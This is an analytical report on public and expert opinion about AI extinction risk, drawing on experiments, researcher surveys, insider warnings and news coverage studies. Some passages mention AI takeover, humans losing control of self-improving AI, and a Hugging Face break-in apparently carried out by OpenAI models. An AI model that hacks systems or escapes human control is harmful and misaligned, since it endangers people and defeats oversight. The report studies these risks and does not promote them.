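Majority support does not show that the argument is correct. Talking Points Memo, reporting the Politico numbers, cautioned that public opinion is a poor guide to reality on this subject. In YouGov's series, liberals and conservatives were almost equally worried in 2023 but 17 points apart three years later. Any system capable of ending the human race would threaten both groups equally, so at least one of them must have been responding to something other than the size of the danger.

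## Experiments: what happens when people hear the argument

To measure the warning's effect, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group the argument and another something different or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear gap between the groups' answers must come from the reading. A warning of extinction might alarm people, or it might seem so far-fetched that they dismiss the person who gave it.

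In the experiments so far, people who heard the argument became somewhat more worried, at least for the next few minutes. There is much weaker evidence that this worry lasts or leads anyone to act.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics in the AI ethics camp expect warnings about extinction to do damage by drawing limited attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and lost jobs. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Britain's House of Lords also said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

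The critics who raise this objection also want AI regulated, so it bears on whether the advocates are losing. If warnings about extinction made the public care less about bias and job loss, each success for the advocates would weaken the wider case for regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

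The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash marks questions the experiment did not include.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
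| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small effect that appeared both times. The only hint of distraction is the −0.42 from May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The same headlines seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely, but that result was weaker still. Neither shift reappeared in a larger sample in June. In February, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. This fits with *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the advocates' side, which argues that fears about AI tend to add to one another.

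After reading headlines about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

### Legislators, editors and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they may have to choose between concerns that one person can hold at once. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Hoes's own claim is weaker than her paper's title. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to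 present problems".

The samples were also entirely American and British. Some of the harms at issue fall on people elsewhere, such as Kenyans exposed to organised misinformation. A survey of Americans' own fears cannot settle whether rich countries overlook those harms.

But the institutional version of the objection needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step could be wrong. The release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and companies have commercial reasons to deal with immediate harms that embarrass them. Landau-Taylor's history of how the movement helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started supports the investment step more than this reply allows, but it does not show that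 regulators neglected bias or job loss as a result. To show that, critics would need records of how legislators and editors spent their time. The objection has already failed when tested on individuals, and it remains unproven for institutions until critics produce such records.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a fuller version of the argument than a headline can give. Nate Soares spent 13 minutes making the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, for example that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

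*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

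Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' decline comes from two people, too few to show that expertise makes the argument less convincing.

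Survey respondents also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Although the question used the word "priority", it measured only agreement, because respondents didn't have to rank AI against anything else.

Without a control group, the survey cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being asked twice or of wanting to be polite to the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk on human extinction. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The audience was not typical of Harvard either, where about 40% of undergraduates agreed with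 the same statement about global priority in 2024. Another 40 people answered the survey before the talk but not after it. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the true rise was smaller. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper themselves, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the survey.

People arrived at the talk with similar estimates, however familiar they were with the argument. This is awkward for the advocates, because if hearing the argument raised people's fears permanently, those who had heard it many times should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The comparison is rough, since newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may already be unusually anxious, but it gives no sign that earlier exposure had a lasting effect.

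*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of a self-selected audience by recruiting Americans online for a study of perceptions of AI and randomly assigning some of them to read excerpts from three articles about its catastrophic dangers. The 97 readers included in the analysis came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the advocates' case. The results on control and testing are less reliable than the one on society, because the study asked different questions about those two topics before and after the reading but kept the question about society the same. This part of the study, too, compared people's answers only with their own earlier ones.

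### Extinction against other warnings

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that other warnings about AI would work better than warnings about existential risk. In October 2025 the researchers, who work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to deliberate misuse, did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

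Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win audits and testing rules that would also cover catastrophic harms. The ranking supports only part of that conclusion. A message that ranks last can still change minds, as the existential headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's study, and people may be poor judges of what would get them to sign a petition. In focus groups, participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

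Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether the jobs message, the highest-ranking theme, makes people more willing to sign real petitions. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read either a statement about AI and automation attributed to an invented politician or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of three petitions on Change.org. An optimistic statement lowered that willingness by 3 points and a balanced one by 3.5. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did.

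### Messengers, and the argument about China

Warnings from the people who build AI do not persuade everyone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants registered their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the next round, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. The risk now seemed real to both groups rather than conjectural, and many participants were horrified.

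Engagious did not assign people at random and rewrote other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, which may partly explain why national opinion had moved so little. The groups also supported specific rules, such as compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Advocates may therefore be able to win support for more modest policies like these without convincing people of the extinction risk.

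Some conservative men in these groups objected that domestic rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of them therefore favoured a binding international agreement, which no single country can deliver. This preference extends beyond American conservatives. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including China and the United States, found that people on average preferred international to national regulation, and safety to innovation.

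Other surveys have presented people with counter-arguments. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties favoured five proposals to regulate AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Like the AI Policy Institute's forced choices, these results show which position people choose when they hear both sides. They do not measure how much the China argument changed people's views, which would require a comparison group that never heard it.

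### How long the effect lasts

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured effects in a single session. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they report only the results for beliefs in the main text of their article. The best evidence on how long effects last comes from Battiston and colleagues, who surveyed 2,991 of their participants again a couple of months later. By then, those who had read the pessimistic statement were no more likely than other participants to want government intervention. An American presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened between the two surveys, and either could have outweighed the effect of reading a few paragraphs.

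Persuasion on other subjects also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their views remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that human persuaders initially shifted attitudes by 7.3 percentage points, but five to ten months later the shift was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If warnings about superintelligence fade at similar rates, most of the six-point rise at Harvard would be gone by the end of the year. Advocates would then need to keep repeating the argument, or depend on events like the Hugging Face break-in to remind people of it.

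## Experts and insiders: who gives the warnings and who rejects them

People who understand AI disagree about its dangers, though news reports often credit the warnings to "AI experts" as if they all agreed. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe was 10%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. As many wanted AI to develop faster as wanted it slower. Advocates of caution can fairly say that their fear is common in the field, but not that the field backs their demands.

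### What researchers say about extinction

Most of the survey evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how likely a disastrous outcome is. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the four rounds of the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 but AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

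| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of catastrophe | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The first two medians, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), are for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The last two are for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

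The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change, because people favour round numbers and the median jumps from one to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2%, the figure Kestin and Soares cite for 2023, to 18.3%. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked randomly chosen groups three versions of the question, and one version already had a median of 10%.

Wording affects the forecast dates far more than the extinction answers. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024, they gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in the 2023 answers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and could not explain it. On extinction, between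 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction makes extinction seem more plausible. The response rate is another weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and heard back from 10%, down from 15% the year before. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate the field's concern.

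Grace answers both points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, which means few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, also gave a median of 5%.

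Equal medians can still hide differences between experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, as advocates would like to conclude, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn the arguments.

The surveys also miss many of the people closest to the most capable systems, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that skill in AI research does not make someone a skilled forecaster. AI Impacts makes fairly modest claims about the results, mainly that they disprove the assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried, which they do convincingly.

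Computer scientists disagreed about the risk from AI long before today's AI companies existed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In their own survey, in 2012 and 2013, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average chance of 24% to existential catastrophe if machines reach roughly human ability, while the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited authors in AI gave 8%.

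### Researchers disagree about speed

AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The overall split was almost the same in 2023, according to The Decoder, but the share wanting a "much slower" pace has since grown from 5% to 9%. In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is weak evidence of a shift because the sample is so small.

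The public is closer than researchers are to the advocates' view on the pace of AI. In repeated polls, most Americans said AI was moving too fast. The public and researchers were asked different questions, but the differences are hardly enough to explain such a wide gap. A politician who wanted to justify a slowdown could cite public opinion more easily than researchers' views.

Researchers agree much more about safety research. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give it higher priority. A later survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% did, and AI Impacts' latest round found 72%. Researchers lose nothing by supporting this demand and may gain funding, which makes it easier to support than a slower pace.

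Like the public, experts agree with the warning but do not rank it first. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI whose goals people had set badly.

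The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP. Its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but more than the public does, as Portfolio reports. The institute asked panellists to predict how many of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average prediction was 23%. The first version of its report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader noticed, and the institute corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. An earlier pilot, run by the institute and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, included only eight AI experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of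 accurate predictions (METR, 2025).

Experts give more alarming answers when disaster is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 risks from AI each have a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The paper's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

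### Who signs what

Researchers answer surveys anonymously but sign open letters by name, so the letters show what they will defend in public. Three such letters since 2023 contain very different requests.

| | Statement on AI risk | Statement on superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Demand | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
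| Signatories | Leading scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Scientists including Hinton and Bengio, and public figures from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, but not the heads of those companies | Employees of AI companies |
| Number | Over 350 | Over 800 at its launch | Over 1,300 |
| Place on the ladder of measures | None | Ban | None yet, since it asks for the means of pacing |

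The first statement had the most impressive signatories for its size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many were independent of the industry and argues that their warning should be taken seriously. The statement was also the easiest to sign, because it committed nobody to any policy. When a later statement called for a ban, the company heads did not sign. The condition for lifting that ban is close to the one most Americans accepted in the Future of Life Institute's poll, so on this question too the public is closer to the advocates than the industry is.

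The July 2026 letter matters most as evidence about insiders. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* counts more than 1,300 signatories, all of whom are paid for the work they want to be able to limit. They asked for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but not for anyone to use them yet, so employees who want to slow down now and employees who only want the option could both sign it.

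### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one of his posts, which drew 24 million views within two days.

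The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

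More estimates followed. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Neel Nanda's estimate, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's.

| Who | Connection to the companies | Estimated chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
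|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

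Hubinger's 10% is a much stronger claim than the 10% median in AI Impacts' survey, because his estimate is for extinction alone within ten years, while the survey question has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody intervenes, so it could fall sharply if somebody did. Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, also avoided a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

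The insiders who speak up are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in a series of video interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading companies, which the advocacy group Palisade Research published after Coxon resigned. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-placed insiders think extinction is quite likely, but not how many do.

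Through the autumn the warnings came from more senior people. On 28 September Hinton and Bengio, the field's best-known critics, published a paper with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic. Hinton also briefed Congress, which he thinks has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

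Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's post but noted that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China to make the halt international. Their disagreement shows why more insiders voicing alarm doesn't mean more support for any one policy. Wang's position on what to do about the danger remains closer to that of the companies that signed nothing in 2025 than to Fithian's.

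### Does intelligence keep scaling?

Advocates of caution must first answer Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, a machine could far surpass people in mathematics without being able to take over anything.

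Alexander replies with evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI models, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, across subjects from grammar to programming. He also recalls a spoof paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

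This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point about experiments, because a correlation among test scores cannot show how far thinking can replace waiting for a trial to finish. Pachocki's reply concedes more to Pinker. He wrote that AI does not have to match every human ability to be "very useful or very dangerous", and only has to surpass enough of them. On this view, intelligence can be very uneven, and the dispute is about which abilities are enough. Hacking and persuasion might be enough, and neither requires a laboratory.

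### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. However quickly the models improve, organisations still have to redesign their work, satisfy regulators and learn where the technology fails. That leaves time to adapt, and they think familiar tools such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access can keep people in charge. They oppose drastic restrictions, partly because they think keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. LEAP's forecasts are reasonably consistent with this view. Its experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, which would be a large but gradual change.

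Advocates answer that the worst dangers could arise before AI is widely adopted. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in had never been released. AI research also happens within the companies, so it could speed up while the rest of the economy was still learning to use AI. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on AI risk, adds in the L.A. Times that slow adoption isn't reassuring either, because as AI automates more of the economy "we are handing over more and more power to it".

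Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people detected the Hugging Face attack and responded to it, as they do with other hacks. The two sides differ most over whether AI can accelerate its own development without being held up by slow steps in the outside world. *Will AI kill us all* describes systems that already propose and test changes to themselves, but cautions that such results do not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration. The evidence doesn't yet settle the question, but researchers seem to take the possibility more seriously than they did. In 2016, half of AI Impacts' respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong. In the small Cybernews poll ten years later, 48% thought that AI capable of accelerating its own development already existed or would within two years.

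### Language models as a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the companies are taking the wrong approach. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text never acquires a reliable model of how the world works, so it cannot plan as people and animals do, and making it larger will not help. Gary Marcus has long argued, similarly, that these models imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably outside them. Many researchers partly agree. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought present methods were enough.

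The record of specific examples favours the other side. Alexander recalls that Marcus once pointed to models that could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. GPT-4 could, and its successors went on to much harder mathematics. Each such failure proved temporary, which is a reason to doubt that the next one shows a permanent limit, though one may still exist.

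Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument would only delay the risk, not remove it. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually by another method, and nobody can predict when that breakthrough will come. His argument weakens the case of those who, like Coxon, speak of the end of the decade more than that of advocates such as Russell and Toner, who never relied on a near date.

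### Warnings that serve the companies

Finally, some critics suspect that the industry gains from frightening people. Savage Minds accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forecasting terror from the models they design, proposing how to regulate them, and then releasing them anyway. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* argues that nobody has an empirical method for calculating the odds of extinction from a machine that does not exist, and that the people supplying the odds have commercial interests in the rules that might follow. Some insiders partly agree. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

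Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more fear in private than in public, a claim outsiders cannot check. But it is hard to see what Anthropic gains when its head of alignment research says it is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, or when an employee leaves calling it irresponsible. The suspicion that warnings are marketing is more plausible for chief executives, who can shape regulation, than for staff who criticise their employers by name.

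Commercial interest can't explain the survey results either. Most of AI Impacts' respondents had no special interest in the subject, and computer scientists were divided about machine takeover decades before companies began selling chatbots.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes from the spread of answers in the 2024 survey that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, since either is far too high. That holds if the policy gives up little, but if it means giving up most of what AI could do for medicine, the difference between 2% and 17% matters a great deal.

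Another reader pointed out that some low estimates may already assume that governments will step in. If so, citing them as a reason not to regulate would be circular. The Indian Express' columnist trusts none of the estimates of extinction risk but still wants regulators to test powerful systems before release and make sure that a human can stop them, which is a stronger demand than the one 1,300 employees signed in July.

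## News coverage: how much attention the warnings get

Most people learn what researchers think about superintelligence from the news, if they learn it at all. The advocates could therefore be losing if news outlets run few stories about the danger, or if they run many but publish far more about new chatbots, share prices and data centres. Studies of coverage since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 count against the first possibility and mostly support the second, but none covers the period after mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count for 2026, when fear of extinction led the evening news.

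### How researchers measure attention

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count articles in a news database. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI, which produces text and images, between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage peaked in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. The JRC attributes the later peaks at least partly to advances in the technology. In May 2023, Hinton also left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. Because the count doesn't show what journalists wrote about AI, it can't show how much of that month's coverage was about either event.

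Researchers sort articles into themes by hand or with software. People can follow an article's argument, but they can't read as many. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of debate in Sweden, used 74 hand-coded articles. Software can process hundreds of thousands, but it may sort an article by particular words and miss its point.

The choice of categories limits what a study of news coverage can find. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) calculates the share of each country's articles that report each type of risk in a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That taxonomy has no separate category for extinction. It also puts AI that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes in the same broad group as AI that works badly, so that group's share of coverage could rise because of stories about either rogue agents or faulty chatbots.

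Google Trends, which tracks what people search for, reports a term's popularity relative to its own peak, not the number of searches, so a rarely used phrase can rise by thousands of per cent. Its figures also sometimes move for no known reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and fell back the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation that opened on 6 June, though the dates did not quite fit. Public worry rarely starts and stops so abruptly, so a fault in the data seems at least as likely.

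The choice of search terms also matters. *AI Anxiety Surges Among Americans in 2025* reports that Americans worried more about losing control of AI than about losing their jobs. The claim rests on an analysis in which Cybernews and the firm nexos.ai treated Google searches for phrases such as "is ai legal" as signs of worry. A student checking the rules on homework might type that phrase, and it doesn't suggest a fear of superintelligence.

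None of these methods shows what any particular person read. To learn that, researchers have to link coverage to readers, as *The next media fueled moral technology panic* did by combining an analysis of news about ChatGPT with repeated surveys of a Dutch panel.

### Few stories, or many outnumbered?

Warnings were common in the news after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after the release, using software that detects "frames", the typical situations that words call to mind, such as an attack or a purchase. AI news grew so much that almost any AI-related subject got more space, even if its share of the total shrank. The tone also became more cautious and sometimes alarmist. Critics at the time complained about the number of warnings. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes doomsday scenarios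 as being everywhere by June 2023, when the cover of Time magazine read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Freethink cites striking headlines rather than a count, but they fit the measured change in tone.

The evidence better supports the idea that other stories outnumbered the warnings. In a sample of news from 27 countries, existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of harm, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. That ranking covers only articles about harm, so it leaves out most news of products and investment. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found significant differences between countries in coverage of every type of risk except privacy and security, so results from the United States may not hold elsewhere.

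*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Its software scored 18.3% of them as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neutral. Coverage centred on Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and the chief executives of technology companies. The negative share does not measure how many headlines were about danger, because software that scores tone might well rate "Scientists call for AI treaty" as neutral. The preprint also found that coverage declined gradually towards the middle of 2025, shortly before commentators declared that the advocates were losing. A fall in all AI coverage would have made the warnings less visible even if their share of it had stayed the same.

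The Swedish study suggests that warnings get more attention in commentary. Its coders placed 9 of the 74 articles in a group about risk, including one that called ChatGPT a small step from AGI and a major existential risk for humanity. They placed 16 under ethics, 6 under the economy and 5 under the labour market. Most of the coders' summaries describe an author arguing a case, so the articles were probably opinion pieces, which don't need a product launch to prompt them. With so few articles, a handful more on any theme would change the order.

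How journalists write about AI can matter as much as how often they mention the danger. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found the reporting more critical than complaints about hype had led them to expect, but it repeatedly treated AI's advance as inevitable. Such articles could mention extinction often and still do little for people who want to slow development, because there is no reason to campaign against something inevitable.

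### How mentions can rise while their share falls

Both sides of this dispute can cite accurate numbers. For example, a hypothetical newspaper might publish the same number of articles every year while its coverage of AI quadruples.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Articles about AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| AI articles about products and investment | 500 | 3,000 |
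| AI articles that mention the risk of extinction | 100 | 200 |
| Extinction as a share of AI articles | 10% | 5% |
| Extinction as a share of all articles | 0.2% | 0.4% |

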